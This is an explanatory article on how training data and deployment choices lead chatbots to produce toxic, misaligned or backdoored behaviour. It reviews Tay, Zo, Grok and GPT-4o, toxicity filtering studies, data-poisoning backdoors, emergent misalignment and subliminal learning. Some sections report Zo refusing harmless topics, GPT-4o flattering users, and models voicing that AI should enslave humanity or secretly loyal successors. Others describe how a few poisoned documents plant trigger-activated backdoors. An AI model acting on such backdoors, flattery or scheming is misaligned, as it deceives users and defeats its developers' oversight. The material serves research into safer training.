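xAI's account is more specific than anything Microsoft published about Tay. The company wrote that it had found the responsible lines through experiments and ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It did not publish the results. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), which prints the opening of the statement, includes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

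That fairly describes what changed on 7 July, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. Instructions to be blunt and match a thread's tone contain no antisemitic ideas, so the model must have got those from its training data or the posts in its input. Engadget notes that users had not asked for some of the Nazi references. A model with stronger training against hate speech might also have refused the same instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) likewise concludes that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed.

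Czopek also found that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI said in its statement that old instructions had returned by accident and were to blame, but it had deliberately given Grok this similar instruction only days earlier.

Grok's earlier posts soon affected its output again, through web search rather than training. On 15 July, xAI explained that Grok 4, a newer version, had no surname and searched the internet when users asked for one (Willison, 2025). It found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI changed Grok's instructions to prevent this.

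Microsoft had faced a milder form of the problem in February 2023, when the new chatbot in its Bing search engine made hostile and emotional remarks in long conversations. The company said the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, and it temporarily limited each conversation to five exchanges.

Grok still produced antisemitic posts after the July instructions were removed. In November 2025, French prosecutors added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to an existing investigation of X. The posts, written in French, repeated a common false claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. They may have had a different cause from the earlier ones.

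### What developers changed

In its 2016 post, Microsoft wrote that the challenges of designing such systems were "just as much social as they are technical" and that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. Quinn had already objected to this way of thinking, writing that designers who did not ask how their product could hurt someone had failed. Other critics noted that Twitter's harassment problem was well known before Tay arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI and taught it the importance of accountability, but none of these statements describes a technical fix.

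After Tay, Microsoft blocked many sensitive subjects in its next English-language chatbot, Zo, which it launched on Kik in December 2016. Zo refused to respond to mentions of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly, although it would talk about Christianity. Yet in July 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Blocking subjects therefore stopped harmless conversations without reliably preventing offensive replies. Microsoft closed Zo in 2019.

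Most developers have since stopped letting public conversations change a model directly. They release a model with fixed weights, collect conversations from users who permit it, and filter these before training a later version. A hostile group can still contribute examples, but staff have weeks to notice a surge of similar messages, and they can test the new version before releasing it. However, the model cannot learn from a correction on the day a user makes it. Developers partly make up for this by letting chatbots search the web and keep notes about individual users, which gives outsiders other ways to influence the replies.

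Developers also test for abuse more deliberately through *red-teaming*, in which staff or hired outsiders try to provoke harmful output before the public can. OpenAI had more than 50 experts probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023. A tester who typed "repeat after me" into Tay and added a slur would have quickly found its best-documented weakness. Such tests have to cover the whole product, including its instructions and the live posts it receives. xAI said it tested Grok's behaviour before releasing changes, but the July update still reached the public.

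Delay and filtering offer less protection when the users mean no harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that these can favour agreeable answers. A filter for trolls would not have removed those ratings, because they came from ordinary people who liked the answers.

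## Toxic text in the pretraining corpus, and what filtering does

A language model can produce abuse that no user has taught it, because the web pages in its pretraining corpus contain plenty. The usual loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next:

$$\mathrm{loss}=-\ln p_w(\text{next word}\mid\text{text so far})$$

Suppose the phrase "people from that town are" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by an insult 3 times and by something harmless 97 times. If all the harmless words count as one outcome, a model that gives the insult a probability of 0.03 has an average loss of 0.135. A model that gives it 0.001 has a higher loss, 0.208, so training raises the probability towards 0.03.

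An insult is the same training target whether a court report quotes it, a villain in a novel says it or a forum user means it, because the loss does not depend on why it is there. The model uses the surrounding words, so it will assign a slur a higher probability after "he shouted" than in a recipe. But the context only teaches it where abuse tends to appear, and it will produce abuse in similar places.

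### *RealToxicityPrompts*

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened in the models of the time. They had millions of passages to score, so they used Perspective API, an automated tool from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments rated by people. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.9 means that a text is very likely to be toxic by this estimate, but it doesn't measure how toxic the text is.

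The researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts scored below 0.5 and counted as harmless. Five models each wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. The researchers took the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations and reported the average across prompts. They also reported the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

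For harmless prompts, that share ranged from 44 to 60 per cent, depending on the model, and for toxic prompts it ranged from 82 to 90 per cent. Model size made little difference. On the harmless prompts, the share was 50 per cent for GPT-3 and 48 per cent for the smallest version of GPT-2, although GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights.

A model that writes an insult 3 per cent of the time, as in the invented corpus, has a 53 per cent chance of writing at least one in 25 attempts, so these figures do not mean that half of all replies were toxic. The prompts were also unusual. Half of the sentences they came from were toxic, so at least 27,000 of the harmless prompts must have been the first halves of toxic sentences. Harmless prompts that led every model to write highly toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off after words like "full of".

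Gehman and colleagues also found good evidence that the toxicity came from the training text. In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3 per cent of documents scored as toxic. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text from 48 to 23 per cent, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77 per cent. Banning a list of slurs and swearwords from the output lowered it only from 48 to 43 per cent.

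Later models improved on some of these results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained on C4, a web corpus in which only 0.6 per cent of documents were toxic. Without a prompt, the model produced toxic text in 16 per cent of sets of 25 outputs, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-2. With harmless prompts, the figure was 44 per cent, hardly better than GPT-2's. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a much larger model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than the original when asked to be respectful.

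Current chatbots have had far more training of that kind, so the 2020 figures do not apply to them. An exact comparison is difficult because Perspective's owner periodically changed the model behind the scores without giving version numbers (Hartmann, 2026). Researchers will not be able to score new models with Perspective after 31 December 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

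### How a filter chooses what to remove

The obvious fix is to delete toxic text before training, and the simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word on such a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) notes that the list was originally made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions, and that it includes "sex". The filter would remove a page of sexual health advice containing that word but keep a cruel page that used only ordinary words.

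Other filters score each document with a classifier and delete every document above a chosen threshold. Developers have often used Perspective for this. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), an engineering manager at Jigsaw said that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

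Even an accurate filter can delete more harmless text than toxic text, because toxic text is rare. Suppose 20,000 of a million documents are toxic, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. It deletes 18,000 toxic documents and 29,400 harmless ones, and leaves 2,000 toxic documents. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would catch some of those 2,000, but would also delete more harmless text.

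Filtering mistakes affect some groups more than others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this to the labels. Raters who do not know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Much online abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in comments that really are toxic. A classifier can then treat these words as signs of toxicity and give a high score to a sentence like "I'm a gay man". A hiring model can similarly treat "women's" as a sign that an applicant should be rejected.

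Xu and colleagues tried several methods of detoxifying GPT-2 that relied on such labels. They measured the damage by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One method, which adjusts the model's internal numbers as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of White Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, strengthening the correction widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times its perplexity on equivalent tweets in the other dialect to almost 400 times.

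These methods correct a trained model without changing its corpus. Welbl and colleagues tested filtering by deleting documents from C4 at three Perspective toxicity thresholds and training a new model on each filtered version. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Delete documents scoring above | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
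|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering worked, but with diminishing returns. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents and improved the result on harmless prompts by only three points. If Perspective's scores are accurate, each of those documents was at least 90 per cent likely to be harmless. Checking the model's output without filtering the corpus was more effective. When a separate classifier rejected toxic drafts, with up to four attempts per continuation, the share for harmless prompts fell to 5 per cent.

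Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification. The models also became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. This is a serious drawback, since a company might adopt a filter partly to protect them.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, looked for wider side effects by training 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on differently selected text. Models trained without the most toxic documents wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity. The weaker recognition of toxicity matters to a website that wants a model to moderate its comments, because the model has to identify abuse.

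Filtering for quality had the opposite effect, making models better at most tasks, even with less data to learn from, but more likely to write toxic text. Quality filters favour text that resembles sources like Wikipedia and books, and books were the most toxic category in one of the two corpora the researchers studied. A good novel may contain swearing, threats and violence, so a filter that removes these also removes some good writing.

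Longpre et al. and Welbl et al. both used Perspective to select documents and then to grade the models' output. Hartmann criticises this practice, which was widespread. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that has never seen the dialect will get a better grade for avoiding it.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes models worse at recognising abuse, some toxic text might be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using text from 4chan, the message board whose users had tried to provoke Tay. They trained models of about one billion weights, each on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the total. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

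Their reasoning concerns the directions that concepts occupy in a model's internal numbers, like the gender direction in word embeddings. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

Each $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine similarity used for word embeddings. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8. Moving the model five units away from toxicity would also move it four units away from medical vocabulary. When the researchers added more examples of a rare pattern to a tiny artificial model's training data, the pattern became less entangled. They expected toxicity to behave the same way,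 which would make it easier to remove without damaging anything else.

The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and models trained with 10 per cent, the proportion that gave the best results. The scores come from Perspective and range from 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from toxicity as it writes, and preference training (here DPO) teaches the model with pairs of better and worse answers.

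| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, as expected, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model, though the gain from fine-tuning was very small. The preference training result is the most relevant to commercial chatbots, because their makers use similar methods.

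Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest score but raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, a sign of damage to its general ability. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65, and the model still did better on ToxiGen than the strongly steered clean model, whose loss was 2.88. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the advantage of steering the 4chan model nearly disappears when the two models have similar losses. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88.

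Steering began to work less well with more than 10 per cent 4chan text, and Li and colleagues warn that the best proportion will differ for other models. The method also requires whoever runs the model to apply the steering. A company can do this for its own chatbot, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering and get the more toxic version.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

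*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) deals with models whose weights are published. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and people who download a model can often undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They focused on knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with questions that experts consider related to the threat but harmless on their own.

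The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their filter first searched each document for words on a list of specialist terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the remaining documents. A milder version sent some of them to a classifier, which saved many harmless biology texts from deletion. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

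A model could get 46 per cent of the test's multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

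The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless further training on Wikipedia text weakened those safeguards, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

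Filtering failed when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, because the models could read the answer there. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the topic, helped against such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not many for a determined attacker. They think collecting good training text would be harder, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

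### Why both results can be right

The two experiments seem to support opposite advice because they tested the suppression of different things. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish *propensities*, such as a tendency to insult people, from precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words without knowing any rare facts, so deleting abusive documents does not remove the ability and may leave the model worse at recognising what it should avoid. A laboratory technique, however, consists of specific facts that appear in a small proportion of documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily work out the facts from the rest.

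The experiments also measured success differently. Li and colleagues mostly tested whether a cooperative developer could make a model polite, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The distinction between propensities and knowledge is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation. A direct test would remove both kinds of text from the same corpus, then use the same attacks to try to restore what was lost.

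*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful text with an explanation instead of keeping or deleting it. In one format, a parent discusses a sensitive subject with a child and explains why some ideas should be understood but not copied. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from this project did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports better results for the approach as a whole, with the safety learned in pretraining largely surviving later fine-tuning. However, it also finds that the method costs more than safety training afterwards and leaves the model less generally useful.

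### Text about misbehaving AI

A corpus also contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model told "you are an AI assistant" will use this text as a guide to how to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. Misalignment here means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

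One study compared four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first was trained on an ordinary web corpus. The second was trained on the same corpus after a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

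The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. The researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks, so that they could test whether the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

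| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. The stories of good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of questions. The stories of bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the questions they were written for and had no effect on the others. Guessing would produce the misaligned choice 50 per cent of the time, so 51 per cent does not show a preference for bad behaviour. Still, the improvement after filtering suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

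Some of the effect survived later training. The researchers gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on stories of good behaviour. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same effect Li and colleagues found with toxic text, where including examples of bad behaviour early in training makes it easier to correct later.

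Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. When the good stories were added only in the last 1 per cent of training, the misalignment rate after the later training was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were present throughout. The models with good stories lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability.

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting well. The models were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. Each was also too expensive to train more than once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The researchers varied the wording and order of the options, which rules out a simple preference for the first answer.

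An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the idea that such text can change how a model acts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned reward hacking also began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared after further documents, written in the style of pretraining text, broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. On a related problem, Tice and colleagues found that their stories of good behaviour did not stop a model from misbehaving more broadly after narrow fine-tuning on unsafe examples.

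## How a small amount of bad data can change a model widely

Experiments published in 2025 found that a model's behaviour doesn't always depend on the share of bad text in its training data, and that bad text doesn't always look bad. The share of bad text a filter removes is therefore not always a reliable measure of how well it works. In some of these experiments, the models also did things that none of their training examples showed.

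### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested data poisoning during pretraining. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model's training corpus was more than 20 times the size of the smallest's. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus to try to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase.

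The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger phrase, was nearly harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is very high for random text. An increase of 50 meant visible damage. The continuations without the trigger, which served as the control, stayed normal.

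One hundred documents did not work reliably at any model size, but 250 worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Charts published by Anthropic show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results were similar for all four models. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference.

In this experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest, making up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. At the poisoned documents' average length, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so large models would be safer because they train on more text. However,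 a bigger corpus also gives outsiders more places to plant a document.

Clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because it hardly ever contains the trigger phrase. The poisoned documents supply nearly all the examples of what follows that phrase, however large the corpus. A few hostile users can similarly dominate what a chatbot learns about a rare subject. The rarity of the trigger doesn't explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of weight updates on poisoned examples before it learns the behaviour.

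The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. However, an attacker would need access to a company's fine-tuning data, which is much harder to get than it is to publish a web page.

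The study does not show that anyone could corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages, because its largest model is small by commercial standards and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found complex behaviours harder to plant, and that an attacker's main problem is getting text into the training data at all. It defends publishing the result by arguing that defenders can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents.

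### Insecure code and answers about humanity

A backdoored model does what its poisoned examples show. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a less predictable result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a press summary in Japanese, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original model. One answer, to a request for philosophical thoughts, was that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

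*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses two control datasets from the original experiments. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on either dataset did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

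The second control is more informative because it kept the same insecure programs as the labels $y_i$ and changed only the inputs $x_i$, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Someone who writes flawed code for a teacher is being helpful, while someone who slips the same flaws into a customer's program is careless or malicious. Becoming more malicious in general helps a model predict the answers written for the customer, but not those written for the teacher. A model therefore seems to learn different things from the same answer depending on what the answer implies about the person giving it.

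Later results weaken this contrast, because a legitimate purpose reduced the misalignment without always preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the requests with a legitimate purpose and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the teaching requests, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, and GPT-4o showed little of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which training on the legitimate requests made open models worse than they had been, though not as bad as training on the plain insecure code did.

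### How common the effect is

The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the questions showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Betley and colleagues reported both figures, and 6 per cent is still a lot for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

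Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 neutral sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected, but only two of the open models were affected in both training runs, and each of those two has more than 200 billion weights. Dickson's study, which used smaller models, found rates well under 1 per cent.

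Bad data can also affect small models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 gave worse answers on the same test. Some of this is unsurprising, since the test includes questions about people's safety. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice but never after training on insecure code. A developer who safely fine-tunes a model on one dataset therefore can't conclude that fine-tuning it on another will be safe.

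Critics can also object that the datasets are artificial, since no company would knowingly train a model on thousands of sabotaged answers. Dubiński and colleagues concede that their set-up is small and artificial, but reply that real training data may well contain some bad examples among many good ones. They tested that case too.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, answered part of the objection by training models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Some models were trained on the most upvoted answer to each question and others on the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, so the effect does not require machine-written data. The downvoted answers caused more, but the result for the upvoted ones doesn't fit the idea that models pick up on bad intentions, because good chemistry answers don't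 imply any. Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning of any kind, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code is meant to control for this.

### A villain already in the model

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many separate features, each active for a recognisable kind of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misaligned answers. In the pretraining data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona".

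OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the fine-tuning also weakened other features, and that turning some of these back up made the model behave well again. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Turning up a single feature made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

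On this account, the model has already learned from novels and forum posts how a villain talks, and fine-tuning strengthens that character because this is an easy way to fit thousands of sabotaged answers. Learning to sabotage code while behaving normally everywhere else is harder. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this account, finding that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than narrow misalignment. But the same paper reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so the explanation has so far only accounted for a result that was already known.

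The steering experiments are strong evidence that these features affect the answers. The evidence about where the features come from is weaker, because a document can activate a feature without having created it. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without stories about villains. Tice and colleagues' four models included one whose pretraining data had been put through a word filter that left very little text about AI. All four became more broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, but the filter was not designed to remove stories about human villains.

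### Prompts that limit the spread

If a legitimate request makes bad answers less harmful to train on, a developer could add an explanation for those answers to the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this by putting a short instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before every training example. They left the instruction out when they tested the model.

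In one simple experiment, a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to use capitals but answered later questions in English.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If a model gives a sabotaged answer a probability of 0.02, its loss on that answer is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9, and training will change the weights a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only about 0.7, and training will change the weights much less. An instruction that described the model as a writer of code, without mentioning the flaws, did not help.

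Inoculation prompting greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from about 20 to 3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. An instruction that the model was evil only if the prompt contained "an unusual token" also blocked a backdoor, so a developer would not have to know the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment.

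Dubiński and colleagues found that this and other repairs can hide the problem instead of removing it. They asked each repaired model the usual questions, then asked them again in a form that resembled the training data, for example by requiring the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Repair | Usual questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
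| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the examples (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards (GPT-4o) | near zero | 0.41% |
| Giving a legitimate reason in each request (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |

Dilution worked least well, and some misalignment remained even with 5 per cent insecure code. Later training on good examples worked much better. It left only 0.41 per cent of answers misaligned, though a chatbot with millions of users would still produce many such answers.

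Some system prompts could still trigger misaligned answers from inoculated models. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, gave such answers when told only that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". It did so especially often when given a prompt about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, which closely resembles the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

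A model gave fewer misaligned answers when it had learned from answers it wrote itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, when the inoculation prompt was repeated, 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had written the training data itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

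Newer work has reduced the problem without solving it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. In one comparison, this cut misalignment outside the training subject from 41 to 17 per cent, about the same result as ordinary inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces internal numbers in the model similar to those from the inoculation prompt. This could help developers choose which prompts to test, since wording alone is a poorer guide.

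Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training earlier. In their runs on insecure code, a model usually learned the task before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop when the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, where they could not inspect intermediate versions, training with much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Early stopping worked less well for the medical advice, where the broader harm appeared much earlier. One of the large models they had stopped early also still gave bad answers to hostile prompts, so early stopping too can leave some of the behaviour hidden.

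### A preference learned from numbers

All these repairs depend on the developer knowing, or at least suspecting, that something is wrong with the data. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which the data show no sign of a problem. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

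Before training, the student model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt. Filtering the lists for toxicity or forbidden words can't prevent this, because the numbers do not mention wolves. The preference affects only which digits the teacher tends to produce, and each list looks ordinary.

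Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. A made-up model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why a shared starting point could matter. The strength of its preference for wolves equals $a$, and the number it outputs equals $a+b$. Both weights start at 0. The teacher is a copy with $a$ set to 1, so it outputs 1. The student is another copy, trained from the original weights until it also outputs 1. Because both weights affect the output equally, training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for wolves. In a model built differently, the output might depend on weights that don't affect this preference, so training it to match the teacher's output would leave the preference unchanged.

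Cloud and colleagues also proved more generally that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

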